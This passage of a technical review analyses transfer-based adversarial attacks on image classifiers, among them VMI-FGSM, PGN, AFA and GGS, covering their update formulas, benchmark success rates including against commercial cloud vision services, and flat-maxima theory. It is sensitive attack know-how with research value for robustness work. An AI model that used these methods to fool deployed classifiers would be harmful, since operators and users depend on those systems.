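Each of the N shifts rᵢ changes every pixel by a separate random amount between −βε and βε. The gradient variance V(x) is the correction that, added to the gradient at x, gives the mean gradient of its neighbours. It can be negative, unlike a statistical variance, which is a mean squared deviation. If a pixel's gradient is 0.2 at x and averages −0.1 over the neighbours, its gradient variance is −0.3. The corrected gradient is 0.2 + (−0.3) = −0.1, so it moves the pixel down instead of up.

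In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues write the attack in this way, adding V(xₜ) to the gradient at xₜ. The gradient at the image itself cancels out, and the result is MI-FGSM with neighbourhood means in place of gradients. The original algorithm, VMI-FGSM, adds the variance from the previous step instead:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) + vₜ) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) + vₜ‖₁

vₜ₊₁ = V(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with v₀ = 0.

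The first step is therefore the same as I-FGSM's. If M(x) stands for the mean gradient around x, the corrected gradient in every later step is

∇J(xₜ) + vₜ = M(xₜ₋₁) + ∇J(xₜ) − ∇J(xₜ₋₁),

which is the old neighbourhood mean plus the change in the image's own gradient. Suppose that at the next image the same pixel has a gradient of 0.4 and a neighbourhood mean of −0.05. The review's formula gives −0.05. The original gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which has the opposite sign.

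The delay resembles one in stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), a method for training models that Wang and He cite among their inspirations. SVRG saves computation by calculating the gradient over the whole training set only occasionally and using that old result to correct the single-example gradients in between. VMI-FGSM computes a new average at every step, so its delay saves no computation, and the attack ends before using the last average. The gradients also vary for different reasons. In training, they vary because each comes from a random selection of examples, whereas in an attack on one fixed surrogate they vary only because the image changes.

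Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, object that the previous step's variance can't describe exactly how the loss changes around the current image. They are right about a single step, but momentum removes most of the error. With μ = 1 and no normalization, the term −∇J(xₜ₋₁) in each corrected gradient cancels the ∇J(xₜ₋₁) that the previous step added, so the accumulator becomes

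gₜ₊₁ = M(x₀) + M(x₁) + … + M(xₜ₋₁) + ∇J(xₜ).

The review's formula gives the same sum, except that its last term is M(xₜ). The original therefore contains one gradient that is not averaged, which matters most in the first few steps, before the sum includes many averaged gradients. The cancellation is approximate because of normalization.

Wang and He use N = 20 and β = 1.5 with the usual budget of ε = 16 and ten steps. VMI-FGSM then takes 21 gradient evaluations per step, or 210 in total, compared with 10 in total for MI-FGSM. The sampling radius βε is 24, which is larger than the budget, so nearly every neighbour has some pixels outside the ε-box. A neighbour's pixels differ from the current image's by 12 on average.

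### Gains without a larger perturbation

Wang and He tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives success rates in percent for examples made on Inception-v3. The last column is the average over three adversarially trained victim models. VNI-FGSM is NI-FGSM with the same correction.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
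| MI-FGSM | 43.6 | 42.4 | 35.7 | 10.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 71.7 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 27.2 |
| NI-FGSM | 51.7 | 50.3 | 41.3 | 10.9 |
| VNI-FGSM | 76.5 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 28.9 |

Variance tuning improved MI-FGSM's success rate by 11 to 28 points in all 24 pairings of four surrogate models with six victim models each. Against adversarially trained victims, it raised the success rate by a factor of 1.9 to 3.1. Looking ahead and starting with a filled accumulator had changed these scores by at most two points.

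The gains on ordinary victims shrink when the attack also resizes, pads, shifts and rescales the image before computing gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning then added 3 to 7 points on ordinary victims and 14 to 20 on adversarially trained ones. Some of these transformations already average gradients over altered copies of the image, so they may supply part of what the neighbours would. Against nine other defences, the same combination raised average success from 56.5% to 69.6%. (The paper's text gives 66.5%, but the individual results average 69.6%.)

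Wang and He attribute the improvement to the correction stabilizing the update direction and helping the attack escape poor local optima. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues allow a rough check of whether larger perturbations could explain it instead. They compared the original images with the finished examples from five attacks, including MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and both variance-tuned versions. For every attack, pixels differed from their original values by an average of 10 to 11, out of a possible 16. The advantage of VMI-FGSM over MI-FGSM therefore can't come from a noticeably larger perturbation, which remained a possible explanation for the improvement from momentum.

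The same figure fits poorly with the claim about stability. Steadier signs would carry more pixels to the edge of the budget and push the average change towards 16. If each pixel's gradients were completely unrelated from one step to the next, the accumulator with μ = 1 would be a random walk, which stays on one side of zero for long stretches. After ten steps of 1.6, the average pixel would still end 10.7 from its original value. Clipping at pure black and pure white slightly reduces the change in real images, and a range of one unit could hide small differences, but there is no sign here that neighbourhood averaging makes the path much steadier. The individual steps more likely go in directions that work better against other models.

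### Sampling along a line

If the purpose is to learn about the loss around the image, 20 random shifts may be an inefficient way to do it. An image with 268,203 colour values has far more directions than samples. EMI-FGSM, which Wang and colleagues published in the same year as variance tuning, takes all its samples along a single line in the direction of the previous step's average gradient:

ḡₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁, y).

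MI-FGSM's accumulator then uses ḡₜ instead of the current gradient. The standard attack uses N = 11 coefficients cᵢ, spaced evenly from −7 to 7, so it samples points both ahead of the image and behind it. As printed, the formula multiplies these coefficients by an unnormalized gradient, so the distance between the points depends on the gradient's size. At the first step ḡ₀ is zero, so all 11 points coincide with the original image and the step is again the same as I-FGSM's.

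For examples made on Inception-v3, EMI-FGSM reached 72.7% on Inception-v4, 69.9% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 59.5% on ResNet-v2-101. VMI-FGSM scored almost the same on a different random set of images, but used about twice as many gradient evaluations. On the three adversarially trained victims, EMI-FGSM averaged 17.0%, compared with 27.2% for VMI-FGSM. When both attacks also transform the image, EMI-FGSM again compares better on ordinary victims, where it adds 11 to 14 points, more than variance tuning does. On adversarially trained victims it adds 13 to 14 points, slightly less than variance tuning.

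The spacing of the points matters less than their direction. Evenly spaced, uniformly random and normally distributed coefficients gave similar results, within about 2.5 percentage points of each other on every victim model. Widening the coefficients' range improved transfer up to a bound of about 3, made little difference between 4 and 7, and slightly reduced transfer beyond that.

### Weighting the neighbours and penalizing reversals

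The gradient relevance attack (GRA) of Zhu and colleagues returns to random shifts, but uses the current neighbourhood and mixes its mean with the image's own gradient. Let G be the gradient at the current image and Ḡ the mean over its neighbours. GRA computes

s = (G · Ḡ) / (‖G‖₂ · ‖Ḡ‖₂)

W = s · G + (1 − s) · Ḡ

and adds the normalized W to the accumulator. The weight s is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If they almost agree, G needs little correction and gets most of the weight. At a cosine of 0.2, the neighbours' mean gets a weight of 0.8.

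These weights overstate the neighbours' influence, because the mean of gradients that point in different directions is shorter than the gradients themselves. For example, the mean of 20 equally long gradients at right angles to one another would be 0.22 times as long as each of them. At a cosine of 0.2, G would then contribute a vector of length 0.20 and Ḡ one of length 0.18, in units of G's length.

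GRA's other change concerns the size of the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · mₜ₊₁ · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Here m holds a separate multiplier for each pixel. Each multiplier starts at 1 and is multiplied by η, a factor between 0 and 1, whenever the sign of that pixel's accumulator reverses. With η = 0.9, three reversals reduce a pixel's step from 1.6 to 1.17, and the step never grows back. Zhu and colleagues reason that a pixel that keeps changing direction is probably close to its best value, and that full steps make it jump back and forth across that value.

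They base this on the average change of 10 to 11. More than 95% of pixels were still changing at the end, so pixels had not stopped early. They also report that more than half the signs were still reversing, which is hard to reconcile with the average change. If half the signs reversed at random at every step, the average pixel would end only about 4 from its original value. The figure makes more sense if it counts pixels that have reversed at least once, a share that would be 65% if the gradients were completely unrelated.

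With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, GRA's adversarial examples fooled Inception-v4 87.1% of the time and the three adversarially trained models 52.0% of the time on average, almost double VMI-FGSM's 27.2%. GRA's examples also fooled two commercial image-recognition services, Tencent Cloud 68.7% of the time and Baidu AI Cloud 64.8%.

GRA and VMI-FGSM each use 20 neighbours, but GRA draws them from a box of radius 56 (β = 3.5), while the VMI-FGSM baseline uses the standard radius of 24. Wang and He found that a radius of 24 worked best against ordinary models, but that success against adversarially trained models was still rising at that radius. Part of GRA's lead on defended models therefore probably comes from the larger radius alone. The baseline scores match those in Wang and He's paper to the decimal, which suggests that Zhu and colleagues copied them rather than rerunning the attack on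 their own images.

The precision of the relevance weights seems to matter little. For each of the four surrogates, a variant that computes a separate cosine for every neighbour scored 0.2 to 1.1 points lower on average than the version with a single cosine. Other things being equal, the shrinking steps make the perturbation smaller, which usually hurts transfer. The gain is therefore more likely to come from the wider averaging than from the weights or the shrinking steps.

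### Darker copies, frequencies and fitted distributions

The samples need not lie in a small region around the image. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, take them along a straight path from a baseline image b, usually black, to the current image. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), replaces the gradient for pixel i with

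IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/s) · Σₖ ∂f(b + (k/s)(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to s,

where f is the model's output. This formula comes from research on explaining predictions, where it estimates how much each pixel contributed to the result. With s = 20 and 25 steps, MIG takes 500 gradient evaluations per image. On 5,000 ImageNet images, with the vision transformer DeiT-B as the surrogate, it beat MI-FGSM by an average of 30 points on convolutional networks and 22 on other transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, whereas a convolutional network applies small local filters.

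Implementation invariance can't explain why integrated gradients transfer better than ordinary gradients, although Ma and colleagues credit it with much of the improvement. The property means that two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients, even if they work differently inside. Ordinary gradients have this property too, because a function has only one gradient at each point where it is differentiable.

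With a black baseline, the points on MIG's path are darker copies of the image, at 5%, 10% and so on up to full brightness. The factor xᵢ − bᵢ is then the pixel's brightness, which is never negative and usually changes little between steps, so it has almost no effect on the sign. MIG therefore roughly averages gradients over darker copies of the image. Lin and colleagues had already proposed such an average, the scale-invariant method (SIM), in their paper on NI-FGSM. SIM uses five copies, each half as bright as the one before. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the scores of MIG and SIM differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the 13 models, so five widely spaced copies seem to work about as well as twenty.

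MuMoDIG extends MIG on the reasoning that gradients along one straight path are too similar to prevent overfitting. It uses paths from several baselines and forces each path to be monotonic, so no pixel's value both rises and falls along it. It gains 18 points over MIG on VGG-16.

The frequency-guided attack FGSRA generates neighbours by altering the current image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine texture, and changing the strength of one pattern alters many pixels together. VMI-FGSM instead shifts each pixel independently. FGSRA combines the gradients at its neighbours with the gradient at the current image.

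ANDA fits a probability distribution to the perturbations, so the attack can use that distribution rather than a single perturbation. It relies on a statistical result that the points visited by gradient ascent with random noise are approximately normally distributed under suitable conditions.

The benchmark gives the following success rates, in percent, for all these attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ViT is a vision transformer, so it differs more from the surrogate than VGG-16 does.

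| Attack | Where it takes gradients | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | current image | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | random shifts in a box | 70.8 | 31.9 |
| EMI-FGSM | line along the previous gradient | 84.7 | 25.2 |
| GRA | random shifts, weighted by relevance | 84.6 | 46.3 |
| MIG | path from a black image | 69.0 | 24.8 |
| MuMoDIG | several paths | 87.4 | 45.4 |
| FGSRA | altered frequencies | 89.7 | 45.7 |
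| ANDA | fitted normal distribution | 84.5 | 41.4 |

EMI-FGSM beats VMI-FGSM by 7 to 15 points on the three convolutional victims but loses to it by 7 points on ViT. Sampling along the surrogate's gradient seems to find directions that work on similar networks, while random shifts help more with dissimilar or defended ones. All these attacks took ten steps, but the number of gradients per step varied, so the results in the table are not a ranking at equal compute.

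### Would any extra gradients do?

Computing 21 gradients where MI-FGSM computes one helps only if the extra gradients come from different points, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Wang and He's tests of β show this, although they ran them for a different purpose. They kept N at 20 and varied only the radius. At β = 0, every neighbour coincides with the current image, so the attack computes the same gradient 21 times and behaves exactly like MI-FGSM. At β = 0.2, a radius of only 3.2, success was already much higher with the same number of gradients.

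Repeating one gradient is a poor use of 210 evaluations, but MI-FGSM is unlikely to do better by taking more steps, given the decline that Yang and colleagues found with more, smaller steps. Direction tuning, which takes its extra gradients within one ordinary step of the current image, gained 6 points over MI-FGSM on VGG-16, while VMI-FGSM gained 13 and EMI-FGSM gained 27. Extra gradients seem to add little when they come from points close together on the surrogate's path of ascent.

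The EMI-FGSM paper comes closest to a test with equal compute, because Wang and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing the sample points. Adversarial examples transferred considerably worse when the points were sampled along the accumulated momentum than along the previous gradient. Random sampling in a small box was also considerably worse than sampling along the previous gradient on ordinary victim models, but slightly better on adversarially trained ones. The placement of the points therefore affects transfer even when their number is fixed. The comparison puts random sampling at a disadvantage, because the box had a radius of one step, 1.6, whereas VMI-FGSM works best on ordinary victim models with a radius of 24.

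Each additional sample helps less in both attacks. EMI-FGSM improved quickly up to about 11 samples and VMI-FGSM up to about 20, then both improved slowly. Simple averaging would produce this pattern, because the random part of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Twenty samples reduce it to 22% of its single-sample size, and forty reduce it to 16%.

Neither paper compares its attack with the best alternative use of the same number of gradients. The benchmark suggests there are better uses than sampling with random noise. DEM, which averages gradients over several randomly resized copies of the image, scored 93.1% on VGG-16 and 48.2% on ViT, compared with 70.8% and 31.9% for VMI-FGSM. Resizing changes the image but leaves its content recognizable, which may matter more for transfer than the number of neighbours sampled.

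## Do perturbations at flat maxima of the loss transfer better?

A maximum of the loss is flat if the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Neighbourhood averaging already favours flat maxima, and other attacks search for them explicitly. These attacks transfer much better than MI-FGSM, but much of that advantage comes from the averaging that most of them also do. No experiment described here separates the effect of flatness from everything else that changes with the update.

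A one-dimensional example shows why flat maxima might transfer better. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a sharp peak, 10 − 50|d|, and a flat one, 8 − 5|d|, where d is the distance from the peak. An attack that only maximizes the surrogate's loss favors the top of the sharp peak, where the loss is 10. If the victim's loss has the same two peaks, each shifted sideways by 0.1, an image at the top of the surrogate's sharp peak has a loss of 5 on the victim, and an image at the top of the flat peak has a loss of 7.5. The flat peak is better for any shift greater than 2/45, or about 0.044. For smaller shifts, the sharp peak is better because it is higher.

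The example assumes that the victim's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's. If the victim has no peak nearby, flatness on the surrogate doesn't help. The assumption comes from research on training, where the loss on new data is treated as a shifted copy of the training loss. In that setting, a flat minimum is a set of weights that can change a little without raising the loss. Even in training, the benefit of flatness is disputed. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites networks that have sharp minima and still do well on new data, and evidence that flatness and generalization are not strongly correlated in large networks.

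### Climbing from the worst nearby point

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2022, turns the one-dimensional argument into an optimization problem:

maximize over x′ in the ε-box: the minimum of J(x′ + r, y) over all r with |rᵢ| ≤ εₙ.

The inner problem is to find the shift r that lowers the loss most, and so best helps the classifier recover the true label. The outer problem is to find an image whose loss stays high even after that shift. In the one-dimensional example, with a neighbourhood of 0.1, the loss after the shift is 5 for the sharp peak and 7.5 for the flat one, so RAP selects the flat one.

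At each step, RAP runs an inner loop that starts at the current image x′ and takes several sign steps to lower the loss, keeping r within its limit. It then computes the gradient at x′ + r, uses it to update x′ to raise the loss, and discards r. Later papers that use RAP as a baseline run it for 400 steps with a neighbourhood of εₙ = 16. They skip the inner loop for the first 100 steps, and each remaining step takes ten inner gradients and one outer gradient, for a total of about 3,400 gradient evaluations per image.

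### Penalizing the slope

A cheaper way to avoid sharp peaks is to subtract a penalty for steepness. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, started from the objective

J(x′, y) − λ · (largest ‖∇J‖₂ within a distance ζ of x′).

In the one-dimensional example, the sharp peak scores 10 − 50λ and the flat one 8 − 5λ, so the flat peak scores higher when λ exceeds 0.044. The threshold for the shift is the same, because slope times distance gives the drop in loss. The penalty coefficient λ can therefore be read as an estimate of how far the victim's peaks lie from the surrogate's.

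Finding the largest gradient in the neighbourhood is impractical, so the attack, called PGN for "penalizing gradient norm", draws a random neighbour z and works with J(z) − λ‖∇J(z)‖₂ instead. To climb this function it needs the gradient of a gradient's length, which is

∇‖∇J(z)‖₂ = H · u, with u = ∇J(z) / ‖∇J(z)‖₂.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a 299-by-299 colour image it has about 72 billion entries. The attack only needs the product H · u, though, which tells how fast the gradient changes as the image moves along u. A backward finite difference estimates it from two ordinary gradients:

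H · u ≈ (∇J(z) − ∇J(z − αu)) / α.

Write g₁ for the gradient at z and g₂ for the gradient at z − αu, a point one short step downhill. The gradient of the penalized objective is then

g₁ − λ(g₁ − g₂)/α = (1 − δ) · g₁ + δ · g₂, with δ = λ/α.

This leaves a weighted mean of two gradients, with no second derivatives. For example, if g₁ = (0.6, 0.1), g₂ = (0.5, −0.3) and δ = 0.5, the mean is (0.55, −0.1), so the second pixel's value decreases, although g₁ alone would have increased it. PGN repeats this for 20 random neighbours at each step, then passes the average to MI-FGSM's accumulator. It uses 40 gradient evaluations per step, or 400 in total.

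Ge and colleagues compared the finite-difference approximation with exact second derivatives by adding the penalty to I-FGSM, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success on Inception-v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2% with exact second derivatives and to 37.9% with the finite difference. The exact version took 470 seconds for 1,000 images and used almost five times as much memory as plain I-FGSM. The finite difference took 96 seconds and used no extra memory.

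The published formulas have the same problem as those of NI-FGSM. The derivation divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and the algorithm by its L1 norm, so the downhill step is tiny either way. With α = 1.6 and 268,203 colour values, a typical value moves by 0.003 in the derivation and by 0.000006 in the algorithm. With steps this small, the two gradients would be almost identical and the choice of δ wouldn't matter. But it did matter in the experiments, so the code presumably takes a much longer step.

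A related attack, GNP (gradient norm penalty), penalizes the gradient norm at the current image instead of at random neighbours. At a maximum, this penalty can't distinguish flat from sharp, because the gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak. Fan and colleagues make a similar point with the function sin(x²). Its peaks at x ≈ 1.25 and x ≈ 2.80 both have zero slope, but the second is five times as sharply curved, so a penalty has to include nearby points to distinguish them.

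The table gives success rates, in percent, from Ge and colleagues' main experiment, averaged over ten runs with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last column is the mean over three adversarially trained victim models.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 18.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 27.3 |
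| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 74.8 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 36.1 |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 84.5 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 46.7 |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 58.5 |

PGN had the highest success rate on every victim for all four surrogates tested. But it averages gradients over a box of radius 48, twice as wide as VMI-FGSM's. As with the gradient relevance attack, the wider box probably accounts for part of PGN's lead on adversarially trained victims.

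PGN worked best with δ = 0.5, a setting that makes it a form of neighbourhood averaging. Its update is then the plain mean of gradients at 40 points, 20 of them random neighbours and the other 20 a short step downhill from those neighbours. Equal weights would also cancel the most noise if the gradients at both kinds of point were equally noisy. PGN's peak performance at δ = 0.5 could therefore be due to better averaging as easily as to the right amount of flatness.

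### Reusing old gradients for the inner search

Neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, solves RAP's max-min problem separately around many neighbours. In the settings that later papers use, it draws 20 neighbours within a radius of 32 and looks for a point of low loss within a radius of 2.4 around each one. Solving this inner problem properly would take at least one more gradient per neighbour, which is why PGN needs 40 gradients per step. NCS instead keeps gradients from earlier rounds of sampling in memory and uses them to estimate the direction in which the loss decreases, so each neighbour needs only one new gradient.

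Its successor, MEF, comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024). As the name indicates, MEF replaces the loss at a single worst point with an expected value, so one unusually bad point in the neighbourhood counts for less. Experiments show that flat maxima help transferability, but the paper lists as a limitation that the theoretical basis for this link "remains under explored". Ge and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for PGN.

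Published comparisons of NCS and PGN contradict each other. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the victim, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.4% for NCS and 50.7% for PGN. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports 32.5% for NCS and 23.2% for PGN. Both used 1,000 images and the same perturbation budget. Which attack transfers better evidently depends on details of the models or the code.

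### Flat spots with cliffs around them

In November 2025 Zhang and colleagues argued that a gradient penalty can be low where the loss is flat over only a small area, which they call "deceptive flatness". Suppose a peak has a height of 10 and a level top that extends 0.02 to each side, with slopes of 50 beyond. The gradient at the top is zero, so a penalty measured there is also zero. But if the victim's loss shifts sideways by 0.1, the image ends up 0.08 beyond the edge with a loss of 6, below the 7.5 of the ordinary flat peak.

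The adversarial flatness attack (AFA) penalizes a weighted sum of two measures of flatness within a radius ξ. Zeroth-order flatness, which RAP is designed to reduce, is the largest drop in loss. First-order flatness, which PGN is designed to reduce, is ξ times the largest gradient norm.

The two measures are less independent than this suggests. If no slope within the radius is steeper than G, a move of length ξ can't lower the loss by more than ξG, so first-order flatness is always at least as large as the drop. For the ledge and a radius of 0.1, first-order flatness is 5 and the drop is 4, so a true first-order measure detects the cliff. PGN can still miss it, because it tests 20 random points instead of finding the steepest one. The cliff may also lie just outside the radius. Both failures come from the sampling, and a second measure of flatness doesn't obviously fix them.

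For each of 20 random neighbours, AFA computes four gradients. The first, g₀, is at the neighbour itself. The second, g₁, is one step downhill. The change from g₀ to g₁ shows in which direction the loss gets steeper, so the attack takes g₂ one step in that direction and g₃ one step downhill from there. The original objective combined them as

g₀ + λ_f · (β_f · (g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β_f) · (g₃ − g₂)).

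Zhang and colleagues found that the average of this combined gradient turned negative after the seventh step. They took this as a sign that the attack had started going in the wrong direction, and added g₁ + g₂ + g₃ to the formula. But a negative average doesn't show that, because an ascent step lowers the value of every pixel with a negative gradient, and the loss still rises.

The addition nevertheless improved transfer a great deal, and it also turned AFA into almost exactly a plain sum of gradients at 80 points per step. With the standard values λ_f = 0.0032 and β_f = 0.5, the four gradients get weights of 0.9984, 1.0016, 0.9984 and 1.0016. The flatness penalty therefore changes each weight by only 0.16% and barely affects the direction of the update.

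The same paper's ablation is still informative because it includes plain averaging over 20 neighbours as a baseline. The table combines the ablation results with the paper's scores for PGN. All the adversarial examples come from Inception-v3, and "AT" marks adversarially trained victim models.

| Attack | Gradients per step | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3 (AT) | Inception-ResNet-v2 (AT) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
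| Plain averaging | 20 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| PGN | 40 | 81.6 | 64.4 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| AFA, uniform sampling | 80 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| AFA, complete | 80 | 88.6 | 71.1 | 50.2 | 55.4 |

PGN gains only 2 to 6 points over plain averaging here. Compared with the MI-FGSM scores that Ge and colleagues reported, plain averaging gains 27 points on ResNet-101 and 32 to 40 on the two adversarially trained models. The two papers' PGN scores on these victims agree to within a point, so the comparison is reasonable. Most of PGN's advantage over MI-FGSM therefore comes from averaging over a wide neighbourhood, and little comes from the explicit penalty. This isn't evidence against flat maxima, because averaging favours them too. In the one-dimensional example, the mean loss within 0.1 of the top is 7.5 for the sharp peak and 7.75 for the flat one.

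Without any change to the sampling, AFA gains another 2 to 6 points over PGN, using twice as many gradients. More random neighbours alone would probably not have produced this gain, because AFA improved only slightly beyond 13 neighbours per step, so where the extra gradients are computed seems to matter. Generating one example on Inception-v3 took 2.4 seconds with AFA and 0.6 seconds with plain averaging.

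The final row adds what Zhang and colleagues call Monte Carlo adversarial sampling, which shifts each neighbour by 2.4 using a decaying sum of recent gradients. They present it as a way to make the samples more varied. The printed formula contains two minus signs that cancel, so it moves the samples uphill. The sampling adds about one point.

AFA beat all six rival attacks on every victim model in the main tests, which used four surrogates. Some margins were small, such as 0.1 point over PGN with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and MLP-Mixer as the victim. On Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, AFA led by at least 5 points, but that test used only 60 images, so 5 points is three images. The comparison with RAP is especially uncertain because Zhang and colleagues measured 17.0% for RAP against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, while Ge and colleagues measured 56.9%, both using examples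 made on the ordinary Inception-v3.

### Flat but too low

Niu and colleagues, also writing in November 2025, objected instead that PGN and similar attacks find flat regions at a lower loss than they could otherwise reach. Suppose the victim's loss shifts by 0.1 in the one-dimensional example. The loss at a very flat peak, 6 − |d|, falls only from 6 to 5.9. The loss at the steeper peak, 8 − 5|d|, falls from 8 to 7.5 but is still higher.

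The cross-entropy loss makes this a practical risk, because its gradient is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right. Some of the flattest places on the loss surface are therefore images that the attack hasn't altered yet. A penalty on the slope partly favors images that the classifier still gets right, and only the loss term counteracts this. There is slight evidence of this effect in the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which MI-FGSM fooled 99.8% of the time and PGN 98.6%.

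Their remedy, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), changes only where plain averaging takes its samples:

zᵢ = xₜ + |pᵢ| · sign(∇J(zᵢ₋₁)).

Here pᵢ is random noise of up to 32 per pixel, and each pixel moves by the size of its noise value in the direction indicated by the previous sample's gradient. Plain sampling uses the same noise but keeps its random sign. For a pixel at 100 with a noise value of −12, plain sampling sets it to 88. GGS sets it to 112 if the previous gradient was positive at that pixel and 88 if it was negative. The attack averages the gradients at 20 such points and passes the mean to the accumulator, using 200 evaluations in total.

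Niu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the direction, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 20 samples per step for each. The average success rate on eight other models was 63.7% with random directions, 58.8% with the accumulated sum of the step's earlier gradients, and 79.9% with the previous gradient alone. Earlier experiments with EMI-FGSM showed the same pattern. All three options use the same number of gradients, so the 16-point gain over random directions must come from where the attack computes them.

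For each surrogate, the next table shows average attack success on the eight other models, three of them adversarially trained. The averages are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | RAP | PGN | GGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.6 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| ViT-B | 43.2 | 60.8 | 72.3 | 81.3 |

GGS beat PGN with about half as many gradients, and on ResNet-50 it processed 4.9 images per second, compared with 2.5 for PGN and 0.25 for RAP. Its perturbations were slightly smaller than PGN's in Euclidean length (18.2 versus 18.4), so perturbation size can't explain why GGS beat PGN.

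GGS does not lead in every comparison. Over ten repeated runs, its average success rate was 8.8 points higher than NCS's with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 7.0 points higher with ViT-B, but 0.8 points lower with Inception-v3. These averages include results on the surrogate itself, and NCS led by 5 to 6 points on the two vision transformers. PGN also did better than GGS against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the input with an image generator before classifying it, succeeding 47.0% of the time compared with 42.1% for GGS.

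### What the proofs establish

Fan and colleagues approached the question by splitting the victim's loss into the surrogate's loss and the difference D = J_victim − J_surrogate. An example transfers well if its loss on the surrogate is high and the difference is small. They proved that, for small perturbations δ, the average of D(x + δ)² is at most the sum of three averages:

D(x)² + C · ‖δ‖² · ‖∇D(x)‖²

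(1 + C) · ‖δ‖² · ‖∇J(x + δ)‖²

2 · ‖δ‖² · Σᵢ |∂²J(x + δ)/∂xᵢ²|

C is a constant no greater than 1, and J in the last two lines is the surrogate's loss. The first line measures how much the two models differ on the original images. The second contains the gradient of the loss at the adversarial example, and the third contains the curvature there. They concluded that flatness alone does not guarantee transfer, because an example with a small gradient can have a large curvature and therefore a large bound.

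The proof requires five assumptions. Three concern how likely different images are, including that altered images are less likely to occur than natural ones. The other two are that each adversarial example has at least as high a loss on the surrogate as on the victim, and that the surrogate is a ResNet-type ReLU network. The most problematic condition is that the perturbation must be small, because ‖δ‖² is about 330 for the GGS examples in Niu and colleagues' measurements. The bound also depends on the victim only through its behaviour on the original images, so two victims that behave the same on those images get the same bound, even if one of them resists the attack.

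An upper bound also can't show that flat examples transfer badly, only that reducing one term doesn't necessarily reduce the total. Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to mean a small gradient at the example itself, and their attack, TPA, penalizes the average gradient norm at random points around it. That controls the curvature too, since gradients near zero everywhere in a region can't change much within it. PGN already penalizes gradients at random neighbours, although Fan and colleagues describe this as a fundamental difference between TPA and attacks such as PGN. The main remaining difference is that TPA evaluates the loss term at the image itself. TPA also seeks flat maxima under the broader definition, in which the loss stays high throughout a neighbourhood.

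Fan and colleagues report that TPA is the first transfer attack to average a 90% success rate against transformers. Their test conditions seem unusually favourable, because MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate reached 43.1% on a vision transformer in their experiments and 11.8% in those of Niu and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues offer a more favourable bound. In terms of the ordinary loss, it says that the victim's average loss around the example is at least

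J_surrogate(x′) − (flatness penalty) − (largest difference between the two models' losses nearby).

A flatter peak has a smaller penalty and so a better guarantee. But an intermediate step in the proof shows that the victim's loss at the example itself is at least J_surrogate(x′) minus the largest difference between the two models' losses, and this simpler bound has no flatness term. Flatness enters only when the proof bounds the average loss over the example's neighbours, whereas the attacker submits only the example itself.

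Qin's group also developed a theory for RAP. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound that supports seeking flatness but also depends on the discrepancy between surrogate and victim. Its attack, DRAP, therefore computes reverse perturbations on several deliberately different surrogates. All three bounds include the difference between the models, which an attacker with one surrogate can't measure. If that difference is large, a flat maximum doesn't guarantee transfer.

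### Does flatness itself cause the transfer?

Most of the direct evidence on flatness comes from plots of the loss. Ge and colleagues plotted the surrogate's loss around two images, and Zhang and colleagues around four. Each team's own attack had the broadest plateau. Niu and colleagues averaged over 32 images and also plotted the loss on victim models, where GGS reached the highest values. None of these plots shows how the flatness of individual examples correlates with their success on other models.

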